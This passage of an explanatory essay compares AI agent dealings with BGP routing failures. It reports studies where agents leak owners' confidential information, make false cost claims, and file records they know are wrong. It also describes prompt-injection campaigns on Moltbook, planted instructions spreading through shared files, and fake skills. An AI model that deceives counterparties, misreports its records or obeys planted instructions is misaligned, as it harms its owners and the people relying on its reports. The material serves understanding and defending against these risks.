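One settlement in the Salesforce study shows how much an outcome score can miss. A supplier's agent and a customer's agent had to agree on compensation for a series of service failures. The supplier wanted its findings about the causes kept confidential, but its agent told the customer's agent that a surge in the customer's own traffic had made one maintenance job overrun. It used this to justify refusing credit for that incident.

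Both agents then filed the same settlement, with $24,000 in service credits and a new uptime commitment of 99.95%. It passed all ten outcome checks, which included the size of the credit, the supplier's authority to grant it and whether the two filings agreed. None covered confidentiality. In the separate rating of messages, the supplier's agent scored 4 out of 10 for disclosure. A higher score apparently means worse disclosure, because another agent scored 9 for revealing the lowest price its owner would accept. That agent's deal also passed every outcome check.

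Two agents can also file matching contracts that are worse than they need to be. In 73 of the 175 valid agreements in the contract negotiations, different terms would have made at least one owner better off and neither worse off. In one software deal, the seller's agent took the buyer's first offer of $17,400 because it exceeded a floor of $16,000. The agent's files listed another term that would have increased its owner's gain, but the agent never raised it.

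Other work on delegated bargaining has also moved away from measuring success by counting agreements. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) counts a negotiation as faithful only if the outcome is right and the agent has not breached its duties of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that an agent can leak no confidential information and still concede on price under pressure.

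Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested four models as buyers' agents. They closed nearly every deal but won almost none of the available value. GPT-4.1 was both careless and unsuccessful in 95% of these tasks. The three newer models mostly negotiated diligently by the benchmark's standard and still got poor prices. They are a partial exception to the pattern of careless agents, but the standard rewards gathering information and holding out for better terms, which an agent can do without checking whether the seller's statements are true.

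The Salesforce results have important limits. Other AI agents did much of the tagging, and although people verified the tags that mattered most, the team accepts that it may have missed failures. It may also have missed a successful check, and a single one would change the finding from "never" to "rarely". Each model ran only in the software that suits it, so the results can't show whether a behavior comes from Claude, for example, or from Claude Code. The team also designed the scenarios to diagnose failures, and told some agents to deceive. The study is therefore good evidence that these failures occur, but not of how often they would occur in ordinary business.

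### Doubting a claim without checking it

In other experiments, agents had little or nothing to look up, so the results measure how far agents believe claims they can't verify. This varies a good deal between models.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. In one test, a business's description included invented awards, invented reviews or warnings about food poisoning at its rivals. In others, the business planted fake instructions to the customer's agent. GPT-4o and two small open models were markedly vulnerable and sent more money to businesses that used these tactics. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although Gemini was partly vulnerable to a fake emergency notice.

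The resistant models didn't verify anything. The market had no register of awards, so they could only believe the boast or disregard it. They also compared offers much less than a careful buyer would. Every model favoured the first proposal, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time, and rarely or never chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most resistant to manipulation, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. An agent that pays before a second offer arrives has no other price to compare with the first. This agrees with the Salesforce finding, though these models are at least a year older.

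*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested honesty and trust by having each of five models bargain against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials, only one side knew the other's price limit. A judge model scored honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 meant misleading but technically true statements and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The better-informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Their counterparties averaged 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale of credulity, slightly more trusting than neutral. When neither side knew the other's limit, the OpenAI and Anthropic models became mildly sceptical of what their counterparties told them.

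Misleading the other side did not earn agents more, either. The less-informed side usually got the better price, because the informed agent drifted towards its counterparty's opening offer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, uninformed buyers captured about 70% of the gain from trade. The less-informed side may not keep this advantage. When the researchers trained a small model to earn more as a seller, it became less honest, and under one training method the average price rose above what the goods were worth to the buyer. Firms that train agents for profit could produce the same result without intending to.

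A false claim can also leave both owners worse off. In one conversation that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce, a seller's agent with a cost of 22.4 replied that an offer of 25 was below its cost, though it had just worked out in its private reasoning that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6. The buyer's agent then reasoned that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and made a final offer of 26, which would have benefited both sides. The seller's agent rejected it, and no trade took place. A single conversation can't establish that the false claim changed what the buyer's agent did, but the buyer's agent did use the claim in its reasoning without questioning it.

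Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents a true summary of the other side's priorities, which removed the problem of false information. The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. They identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, but made poor use of them. When only the seller's agent had the summary, the buyer's result improved by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the seller's fell by 0.04. The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it did either side's real priorities.

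This resembles the case of the tents, where the agent had the decisive fact but did not act on it. The two Salesforce studies share authors, so they are not fully independent, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues in Edinburgh found a similar pull towards opening prices. If that pattern is general, giving agents more accurate information would solve only part of the problem.

### Unchecked claims and unfiltered routes

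None of these experiments was designed to test the comparison with routing, so what follows is inference. The basic comparison holds up fairly well. BGP and the agents' message service both deliver claims without checking whether they are true, and dependable checks exist only where somebody has built them. Knowing who sent a claim isn't enough in either system. PCCW knew that the false route came from its own customer, Pakistan Telecom. *PCM* (2026) argues that, for agents, a signature proves who sent a message, but the sender is the one whose claims are in doubt.

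Agents resemble routers less in what happens after they receive a false claim. They have no equivalent of routers' fixed preference for smaller address blocks. Some models ignore an invented award while others pay for it, and a misleading price can end up hurting the agent that quoted it. The harm from a false claim is therefore harder to predict from the claim alone than it is in routing.

Agents can also identify a false claim and act on it anyway, whereas a router with a working filter discards the bad routes it identifies. In one of the Salesforce security scenarios, the lead agent isolated the wrong machine. An analyst's agent told it so and named the right one, but the lead agent refused to change its decision. The analyst's agent then entered the wrong machine in its own official record, beside a written account that named the right one. A safeguard for agents would therefore have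 to detect false claims and also stop the purchase or filing, as the software stopped the 13 loss-making deals.

The two cases also differ in who is harmed. A network that accepts a false route mostly hurts other networks and their users. In the dealings between two agents described here, the owner of the agent that accepts a false claim usually bears the loss, as when the shopper went without tents and the buyer without a refund. Owners should therefore have a stronger reason to pay for checks than network operators had to build filters, as long as they notice their losses.

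Owners may well not notice when a weaker agent gets them a worse deal. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the run whose deals were carried out. Two parallel runs, whose deals were not carried out, randomly gave each person either a strong model or a weaker one. Across all the runs, agents using the strong model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, when the median price was $12. These gaps came from differences between the models, and the study did not trace them to false claims. Yet participants rated the deals about equally fair on a seven-point scale, with an average of 4.05 for the strong model's deals and 4.06 for the weaker one's.

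## Can networks fail when every one of them follows its own rules?

Networks can disrupt one another even without a false announcement, like the one that began the YouTube outage, or a configuration mistake, like the careless edit that began the Cloudflare leak. BGP lets each network rank its routes however it likes, and some combinations of rankings can't all be satisfied at once.

### Three networks that never settle

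*The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) analyses these conflicts in general, using a small example called Bad Gadget. The original example has four networks besides the destination. The version here has three and comes from *Interdomain Routing and Games* (Levin, Schapira and Zohar, 2008).

Networks 1, 2 and 3 connect to one another and to a destination, network 0. Each has a direct route to 0, but would rather go through a neighbour:

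- Network 1 prefers the route 1-2-0 to its direct route, 1-0.
- Network 2 prefers 2-3-0 to 2-0.
- Network 3 prefers 3-1-0 to 3-0.

For simplicity, suppose that no network accepts a longer route than these. Network 1 will then go through network 2 only while network 2 goes directly to 0. The updates might run as follows.

| Step | What happens | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
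| 0 | All three start with their direct routes | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 1 | 1 hears that 2 goes direct, and switches to 2 | 1-2-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 2 | 2 hears that 3 goes direct, and switches to 3 | 1-2-0 | 2-3-0 | 3-0 |
| 3 | 1 hears that 2 has stopped going direct, and switches back | 1-0 | 2-3-0 | 3-0 |
| 4 | 3 hears that 1 goes direct, and switches to 1 | 1-0 | 2-3-0 | 3-1-0 |
| 5 | 2 hears that 3 has stopped going direct, and switches back | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-1-0 |
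| 6 | 1 hears that 2 goes direct, and switches to 2 | 1-2-0 | 2-0 | 3-1-0 |
| 7 | 3 hears that 1 has stopped going direct, and switches back | 1-2-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |

After step 7 the routes are the same as after step 1, so the cycle can repeat forever. Other timings can be worse. If all three networks switch at the same time after step 0, network 1 sends its traffic to 2, 2 sends it to 3, and 3 sends it back to 1, so nothing reaches the destination until they switch back.

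Better timing wouldn't help, because no stable arrangement exists. In a stable arrangement, each network already has the best route its neighbours offer. Network 1 must therefore go through 2 if 2 goes direct, and go direct if 2 doesn't, so exactly one of the two goes direct. The same holds for networks 2 and 3, and for networks 3 and 1. But each network has only two choices, so if 1 differs from 2 and 2 differs from 3, then 1 and 3 must have made the same choice, which contradicts the requirement that exactly one of them goes direct.

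Nothing in this proof depends on routers, so agents that keep revising their choices in response to one another could in principle get stuck in the same way.

Griffin and colleagues call the general pattern a dispute wheel. It is a circle of networks u₀, u₁, and so on, each with a route Qᵢ of its own to the destination and a path Rᵢ to the next network on the circle. Each network values the route through its neighbour at least as highly as its own:

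value(Qᵢ) ≤ value(Rᵢ followed by Qᵢ₊₁)

They prove that if a set of rankings contains no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable arrangement, the networks always reach it, and this remains true after any links fail. Some systems with a wheel also settle, occasionally after a long oscillation. One of their examples is stable until a single link fails, and then has no stable arrangement. An operator could therefore run such a system for years without seeing a problem.

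It is much less clear how often this happens on the real internet. Griffin and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability that researchers had observed.

### Why ordinary business mostly prevents this

One possible safeguard is a central registry where every operator would file its routing policy and a program would check the policies for conflicts. Gao and Rexford (2001) give three reasons to doubt that this would work in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*. Many operators would not want to reveal their policies or keep them up to date. Checking the policies is an NP-complete problem, so no efficient method is known for the general case. And a link failure could create a conflict that the check had missed.

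They propose instead that each network follow rules it can apply mostly by itself. Their conditions for stability are:

1. No network is, directly or through a chain of others, its own provider.
2. Every network prefers a route through a customer to a route through a peer or provider.
3. Every network follows the export rule, and so passes routes from peers and providers only to its customers.

The proof finds an order in which each network can choose a route once and never need to change it. The first condition lets us list the networks so that each comes after all its customers. We go through the list from customers to providers, and each network that receives routes from customers takes the best of them. Its customers have already settled, and no peer or provider can offer a route it prefers. We then go back through the list from providers to customers, and the remaining networks choose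 among routes from peers and providers. Their providers have already settled. Peers that haven't settled don't affect the choice, because their routes will come from their own peers or providers, and the export rule stops them from passing those on. Gao and Rexford then show that the networks reach this arrangement from any starting point, in whatever order they update, as long as each keeps updating.

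The three-network ring must break one of these conditions. Suppose network 0 is a customer of networks 1, 2 and 3. Network 1 may prefer going through 2 only if 2 is also its customer. Likewise, 3 must be a customer of 2, and 1 must be a customer of 3. But that makes network 1 indirectly its own provider. In a similar example from Gao and Rexford, only one network breaks the conditions, by preferring a provider's route to a customer's, yet all three can oscillate indefinitely.

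Operators have commercial reasons to meet each condition. A city network tends to buy its connection from a regional one, and a regional network from a national one, so a circle of providers would be unusual. Networks also earn money by using customers' routes and lose money by carrying traffic between their providers, as Hospital would have in the earlier leak example. Gao and Rexford suggest that these habits may explain why the internet had not fallen into lasting oscillation.

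These conditions do not suit every business arrangement, though. Griffin and colleagues point out that many providers consist of several networks under one owner, and rules that make sense between independent firms may not make sense inside a single company. *Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) describes a commercial case from 2001. After PSINet ended its direct exchange of traffic with AboveNet, AboveNet bought a connection from Verio that covered only PSINet and its customers, so Verio had to treat AboveNet as a customer for that traffic. The second condition, which protects all networks, would then have required Verio to prefer AboveNet's routes for reaching other destinations as well, whether or not it wanted to.

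Feamster and colleagues also prove that if every network may choose its rankings independently and hide any route from any neighbour, the only way to guarantee stability is, in effect, to make everyone rank routes by length. Even letting networks prefer a route two steps longer than another can lead to endless oscillation. Operators would find ranking by length very restrictive, because they often have good reasons to choose a longer route. The internet's stability therefore depends partly on commercial habits that BGP does not enforce.

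### Settled in the wrong place

If two networks each prefer to route through the other, two arrangements are stable, and timing determines which one they reach. *BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005, RFC 4264) explains how this can leave traffic stuck on a route that nobody intended.

We can adapt their first example to the invented networks from earlier. Bookshop buys its main connection from North and a backup from a new network, Harbour, which is a customer of South. North and South are peers. Bookshop labels its announcement to Harbour "backup only", meaning Harbour should use the direct link only when it has no other route to Bookshop.

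At first this works as planned. South receives a route to Bookshop from North and passes it on to Harbour. Harbour then has a direct route and a longer one through South and North. The label makes it choose the longer one, so none of its traffic uses the backup link.

Then the link between Bookshop and North fails. North withdraws its route, South does the same, and Harbour starts using the backup. Harbour announces this route to South, which announces it to North. Bookshop stays online through the backup, as intended.

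After engineers repair the main link, North again announces to South its route to Bookshop. But South already has a route through Harbour, a paying customer, and prefers it to one from a peer. South keeps the customer route and sends Harbour no update, so Harbour has no alternative and continues to use the backup. Traffic from South and Harbour now reaches Bookshop over a link that it meant to keep for emergencies, even though the main link works.

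Bookshop can fix this by shutting down its session with Harbour, which interrupts a link that is carrying live traffic. The remedy is less obvious if Bookshop has two backup providers. It might see traffic on only one backup link, but resetting that link would move the traffic to the other, so it would have to reset both at once. In another of the memo's examples, a network uses each of two links as the main route for half its addresses and the backup for the other half. No single reset works there, so the network has to withdraw both backup announcements, run without a backup for a length of time it can't predict, and then announce them again.

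All these cases have a remedy, but the operator who needs it usually can't work out what it is. To understand why the traffic is stuck, Bookshop would have to know how South ranks its routes, and it has no contract with South. Griffin and Huston conclude that no single operator has enough local information to find the cause or plan the repair. They add that an attacker who briefly breaks one session might cause damage that lasts long after the session recovers.

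The conflict in this example comes from the "backup only" label, which Harbour follows because its customer asked it to. The label makes Harbour prefer a provider's route to a customer's, which breaks Gao and Rexford's second condition.

### When announcing true routes pays

So far every network has announced the route it actually uses. A selfish network might do better by lying, and Levin and colleagues study when it would. They model routing as a game in which each network cares only about the route its own traffic takes.

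One of their examples has three networks, 1, 2 and M, that send traffic to a destination D. Network M has no direct link to D. Network 1 prefers to route through 2, network 2 prefers to route through M, and M prefers the route M-1-D. If all three report their routes honestly, 2 sends its traffic directly to D because M has no direct link, 1 routes through 2, and M has to use the longer route M-1-2-D.

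Now suppose M tells 2 that it has a direct route to D. Network 2 switches to M. Network 1 loses the route it preferred and goes direct, which gives M the route it ranks highest, M-1-D. This set of rankings contains no dispute wheel, and the example can also satisfy Gao and Rexford's conditions, so stability doesn't guarantee honesty.

The result changes if networks can verify routes, meaning that a network can check whether a route its neighbour announces is really available to that neighbour. Levin and colleagues prove that with verification and no dispute wheel, no network can get a better route by departing from BGP as long as the others follow it, because any departure that gained a better route would imply a dispute wheel. Under the same conditions, a coalition can't improve one member's route without making another member's worse. Neither result requires payments or fines.

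This result is encouraging, but it needs a strong kind of verification. RPKI would not have exposed M's lie, because M's announcement named the right destination and the lie was about the path. Also, although no network can get a better route without another getting a worse one, the total value to all networks may still be far below what it could be.

*Rational ASes and Traffic Attraction* (Goldberg and Halevi, 2008) challenges the assumption that networks care only about where their own traffic goes. A provider may earn more by carrying more of its customers' traffic, and a malicious network may want to attract traffic to read or alter it. Checking that an announced route exists is then no longer enough to ensure that traffic follows it, because a network with two genuine routes can announce the more attractive one and send the traffic over the other.

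Goldberg and Halevi find conditions that restore honesty, but they are demanding. For example, if networks want to attract traffic of any kind, there must be no dispute wheels, there must be some way to detect false paths, and every network must choose routes only by which neighbour offers them, ignoring the rest of the path. They doubt that rules for announcements alone could remove the incentive to lie in practice. Their objection seems right for commercial networks, many of which are paid according to how much traffic they carry. The theorem of Levin and colleagues is most useful for understanding networks that only want good routes for themselves.

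### The remedy that delayed recovery

Shared safety measures can cause collective failures too. In the early 1990s, unstable links made routes appear and disappear so often that the updates sometimes overloaded and crashed routers. Engineers responded with route flap damping, which temporarily ignores a route that changes too often. One goal listed in *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) was to reduce instability without slowing the recovery of normally stable routes.

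Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, show that damping could fail at exactly this. A router keeps a penalty score for each prefix it hears from each neighbour. With the default settings on Cisco routers at the time, a withdrawal added 1,000 points and a change of path added 500. The score then decayed, halving every 15 minutes:

p(t + 15 minutes) = ½ p(t)

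If the score went above 2,000, the router stopped using the route until the score fell below 750. A route that failed three times at two-minute intervals would reach about 2,740 points and stay out of use for roughly 28 minutes. That seems like a reasonable response to a faulty link.

One failure can look like several from further away. In the main example, networks 1 to 5 all connect to one another, and a sixth, X, connects only to network 5. Network 1 withdraws its prefix once. Network 5 still has stored routes to it through the other networks, and hasn't yet received word that those are dead too. It switches to 5-2-1, then 5-2-3-1, then 5-3-4-2-1, announcing each to X, before it finally sends a withdrawal. X has received three changes of path and one withdrawal, which together count for almost 2,500 points.

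When network 1 comes back, X ignores the route. X has no other way to reach network 1, so the two stay disconnected for at least another 15 minutes. With some of the settings operators recommended at the time, the delay could reach an hour. Mao and colleagues reproduced the effect with real Cisco and Juniper routers in a laboratory. Every router in the example did what its designers intended. X penalized the route as unstable, although it had failed only once, because other networks' attempts to keep it reachable produced extra changes.

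Pei, Massey and Zhang likewise found that damping works as intended only when a route keeps changing. When a route changes just a few times, recovery takes longer than expected from the design. Damping is also a poor remedy for endless oscillation like that of the three-network ring. Griffin and colleagues note that it only makes the cycle run in "slow motion" and gives operators too little information to find the source.

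Operators took some years to change their advice. RIPE's routing working group had published recommended damping settings, mainly so that different networks would behave consistently. Smith and Panigl withdrew those settings in the 2006 *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* and advised operators not to use damping at all. They cited a measurement in which a single route withdrawal produced 41 BGP events a few networks away. Routers had also become much faster, so the original problem mattered less.

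The group reversed part of that advice seven years later. Bush, Pelsser and colleagues (2013), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping*, report that only 3% of prefixes caused 36% of all updates, so a higher threshold could single out the worst offenders. Their measurements show what operators gain and lose at each setting:

| Penalty at which a router ignores a route | Prefixes ignored at some point | Reduction in updates |
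|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 4.2% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 2.1% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.63% | 11% |

They recommended a threshold of at least 6,000 but were wary of changing the default in routers, because that could surprise operators who relied on it. Damping itself was sound enough to keep. The harm came largely from the default threshold that manufacturers had built into routers across the internet, and correcting it meant persuading thousands of separate owners to change a setting.

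### One malformed message, many closed sessions

Two neighbouring routers exchange BGP messages over a session, a connection that they keep open. Under the original rules, a router that received a malformed announcement had to close the session and discard every route it had learned from that neighbour, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Mao and colleagues mention early routers whose sessions closed and reopened repeatedly for this reason, though by 2002 they considered the fault largely fixed.

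A different form of the problem remained because of how BGP handles new features. Announcements can include optional fields, called attributes, and routers may pass on many of these without recognising them. This lets two networks use a new feature even if the networks between them have older equipment, but it also lets a faulty attribute travel a long way. Routers that don't recognise the attribute forward it unchanged until it reaches one that does, which finds the error and closes its session with the neighbour that passed it on. That neighbour did not create the fault. When the session reopens, the neighbour may send the same announcement again, and the session closes again.

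In 2015 engineers revised the rules in a standard called RFC 7606 to try to limit the damage to the routes in the faulty announcement. In most cases, the router now acts as if its neighbour had withdrawn those routes, and keeps the session and all its other routes. If the faulty attribute doesn't affect the choice of route, the router may drop the attribute and keep the route. It still closes the session if the message is too damaged for it to identify the prefixes involved.

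Some equipment still behaved the older way. At about 07:00 UTC on 20 May 2025, an announcement with a corrupt attribute began to spread across the internet. Operators normally use this attribute, Prefix-SID, only inside their own networks. Juniper routers passed the announcement on, and some Arista routers closed the sessions on which it arrived. Many networks had unstable routes, and some briefly lost connectivity.

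The damage came from the combination of the two behaviours. Tolerant routers passed the faulty announcement to strict ones, which then closed their sessions. The networks that lost their sessions had no direct dealings with the network where the fault began. If every router had ignored the error, the sessions would have stayed open. If every router had closed its session on seeing the error, the announcement would have stopped close to where it started. The faulty attribute would also not have reached the Arista routers if the first routers to receive the announcement had removed it.

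## How could one bad message, or one shared habit, disrupt many owners' agents?

The corrupt announcement of May 2025 reached distant networks because routers along the way forwarded a field they did not recognise. Agents can similarly spread a false statement or an instruction planted by an attacker when they copy text from one document into another. Many owners' agents can also fail together without any bad text if they react in the same way, at the same moment, to something like a price. The two problems need different remedies, because a filter that caught every planted instruction would not stop 10,000 agents from switching suppliers at once in response to a price.

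### How a false claim gains support

Suppose a supplier's agent wrongly tells a repair shop's agent that the manufacturer has recalled a brake hose. The shop's agent mentions the recall in an estimate. An insurer's agent reads the estimate and adds the recall to its notes on that car, and a second shop's agent reads the notes and refuses to fit the hose. If the supplier's agent looks for confirmation, it finds an insurer and a repair shop that seem to agree. Each owner sees only something minor, such as a changed estimate or an unsold hose.

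*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same process in general terms: an unsupported claim enters other agents' inputs, reappears in their outputs and looks more credible with each repetition. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) offers a definition of when this has become a system-wide failure. Let S(t) measure how widely the agents have adopted the claim in round t, on a scale from 0 to 1. They have reached a false consensus if

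S(t) > τ

for a set number of rounds in a row, where τ is a threshold chosen in advance. The requirement for several rounds excludes errors that agents soon drop.

Ordinary text has no equivalent of AS paths or withdrawals, which would help here. Without a list of where the claim has been, the supplier's agent can't tell that the insurer's note began with its own mistake. If the supplier later corrects the mistake, the agents that copied it aren't notified. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that records of copying should allow content to be corrected or revoked along the paths it originally took. That may still not be enough, since MAI's false routes of 1997 stayed in circulation after the company unplugged its router.

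### Attempts and successes on Moltbook

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where an agent will read them, hoping the agent will obey. Researchers could count public attempts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026.

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, published the first count of planted instructions in its *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026). Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam collected 19,802 posts over 72 hours and found such instructions in 506 of them, or 2.6%. One account wrote 60 of these posts, nearly all duplicates, which asked agents to upvote posts and follow accounts. The abstract calls such techniques "both effective and scalable", but Riegler and Gautam counted only attempts and did not measure how many agents obeyed.

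*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days and classed 1.48% as explicitly malicious. That category also includes scams and malware, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Two spam campaigns on the site peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute.

There is better evidence that agents sometimes do what a stranger's post asks. In Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, security researchers published posts that led agents to a harmless link. In under a week, the link received visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. Opening a link is a small step, and the test doesn't show how many of those agents would have done something harmful.

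Agents may not then pass such content on to one another. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) searched Moltbook posts up to mid-March and found about 2,000 that tried to make agents spread an idea or instruction, from only about 400 accounts. In nearly every group of related posts, one account or a handful had written most of them. The most prominent campaign depended on seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals. Some other agents repeated the message but stopped soon after the seven did. The one partial exception was a mock religion, whose other followers kept posting a little longer, and people may have helped to spread it.

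Human involvement makes all of this evidence harder to interpret, because some of what looks like one agent copying another could be one person running both. Li (2026) classified active accounts by how regularly they posted, and judged 15.3% to be autonomous and 54.8% to be influenced by humans.

Together, the Moltbook studies show that one poster can reach many agents directly, but they give little sign that agents then pass the message on to each other. Routing differs because routers normally pass on the routes they adopt, while an agent that opens a link usually has no reason to share it.

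### Files that pass between owners

Agents pass content on when their ordinary work includes writing documents for other people. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people who each had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact one another, but their owners exchanged reports, notes and code. The researchers planted an instruction in one file, then tracked whether an assistant remembered it and carried it into a later file that reached the next assistant.

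| Model | Assistants that took up the attacker's goal | Runs in which it travelled at least four steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% |

In larger groups of 30 assistants, with three planted files, the attack reached 60 to 80% of the assistants that used GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those that used either of the last two models. In one run, a single file led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing one assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the assistant could pick up the instruction again from a file still in circulation.

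These results come from a determined attacker in favourable conditions. Every assistant in a group used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model. Tuning it for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 trial jobs, and they stopped tuning it for Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. The main version of the attack also needed assistants to contact an outside service run by the attacker, and many firms could block that contact.

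In laboratory tests, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that susceptibility varied greatly between models and did not consistently fall as models became more capable. In one test, messages asked each agent to take an action, such as running an unknown script, and to pass the request on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of these messages, while GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. But in a team of coding agents, Sonnet did take up a benign idea, advocacy for the welfare of AI systems. In the researchers' private copy of Moltbook, no message that relied on text alone got past the first agent. Unrelated posts distracted the agents, and reposts diluted the message.

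The difference between posts and files probably matters a good deal for business. A post competes with many others for an agent's attention, but an owner asks an assistant to read a particular file and use its contents. Quotes, invoices and contracts are much more like those files than like posts.

### Ten thousand agents and two suppliers

Now suppose that every message is true and nobody is attacking. In this invented example, 10,000 shopping agents each buy one item per round from supplier A or supplier B. A can fill 6,000 orders at $10 each and B can fill 4,000. Each supplier adds $1 to its price for every 1,000 orders above its capacity:

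price = $10 + (orders above capacity ÷ 1,000)

If 6,000 agents choose A and 4,000 choose B, everyone pays $10 and no agent has a reason to switch. Suppose instead that 7,000 start with A, which raises A's price to $11. In the first version, every agent goes to whichever supplier was cheaper in the last round. In the second, only a random fifth of the agents may switch each round.

| Round | All may switch: orders at A and B | Higher price | A fifth may switch: orders at A and B | Higher price |
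|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7,000 and 3,000 | $11.00 | 7,000 and 3,000 | $11.00 |
| 1 | 0 and 10,000 | $16.00 | 5,600 and 4,400 | $10.40 |
| 2 | 10,000 and 0 | $14.00 | 6,480 and 3,520 | $10.48 |
| 3 | 0 and 10,000 | $16.00 | 5,184 and 4,816 | $10.82 |
| 4 | 10,000 and 0 | $14.00 | 6,147 and 3,853 | $10.15 |
| 5 | 0 and 10,000 | $16.00 | 4,918 and 5,082 | $11.08 |

When all the agents can switch, they alternate forever between paying $16 and paying $14. Unlike the networks in the three-network ring, they have a good stable arrangement available, but they keep overshooting it because each assumes that the others will stay where they are.

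When only a fifth of the agents may switch, prices still swing, but the swings are small and the price never goes above $11.20 after the start. Adding a rule that agents switch only to save more than 50 cents stops the swings after one round, with prices at $10 and $10.40. The same rule has no effect when every agent may switch, because the price gaps are then $4 and $6.

Real agents could remember past prices or reserve stock in advance, so this illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast. The mechanism depends on agents making the same choice from the same information at the same time, which is more likely if their owners use the same model and default settings.

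### What the regulators found about the 2010 flash crash

Automated trading provides a precedent. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a joint investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the start to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index as a hedge. The trader used an algorithm that set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. It sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. The same trader had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using manual trading and algorithms that factored in price and time.

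The volume rule was dangerous because of how other automated traders behaved. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then started selling them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report on what followed. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the price of the futures fell about 3%. Firms that profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders then rapidly traded the same contracts among themselves, which the report called a "hot potato" effect.

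This trading increased volume without bringing in new buyers. In a made-up example, if 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders doubled the volume by reselling contracts to one another, the algorithm would sell 18,000.

The regulators did not blame automation alone. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner wrote that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the large sale began. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, some people in the industry doubted the official explanation. The crash is good evidence that programs with different owners can turn a large but legitimate order into a general disruption, even when no message is false. It is weaker evidence about shopping agents, because they watch prices and the algorithm that started the selling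 did not.

### When owners share a model or a source of tools

When many owners' agents run on the same popular model, an attack that works on one agent may work on all the others, even if the owners have never dealt with one another. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real injection attempts from the code-sharing site GitHub on five models. Four never complied, but the fifth, a small, fast model, complied in about one case in five. Such models are a natural choice for agents that process every new bug report on a project.

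In OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 models, instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar material succeeded 2.94 to 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. An average like this can conceal a shared weakness. Suppose 10,000 owners use the same model and the rate is 3%. Each attack might fool about 300 agents, or three attacks in every hundred might fool all 10,000 while the rest fool none. Both cases give the same average, but only in the second could one attack stop every owner's work on the same day. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, since the same model can respond differently from one run to the next and owners give their agents different instructions.

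Buying models from several companies should help, but less if those models share habits. In Microsoft's simulated market, every model tested favoured the first proposal it received.

Agents can also share a source of tools or instructions. ClawHub is a public site that distributes "skills", add-ons for the personal assistant OpenClaw that can run code on the owner's computer. Fortune (2026) reports that someone uploaded 14 fake skills there within days, disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools, and that one reached the front page. Zenity's researchers found that Moltbook's standard setup encourages an agent to fetch a file of instructions every 30 minutes and follow it. Anyone who gained control of that file could try to redirect thousands of owners' agents at their next check.

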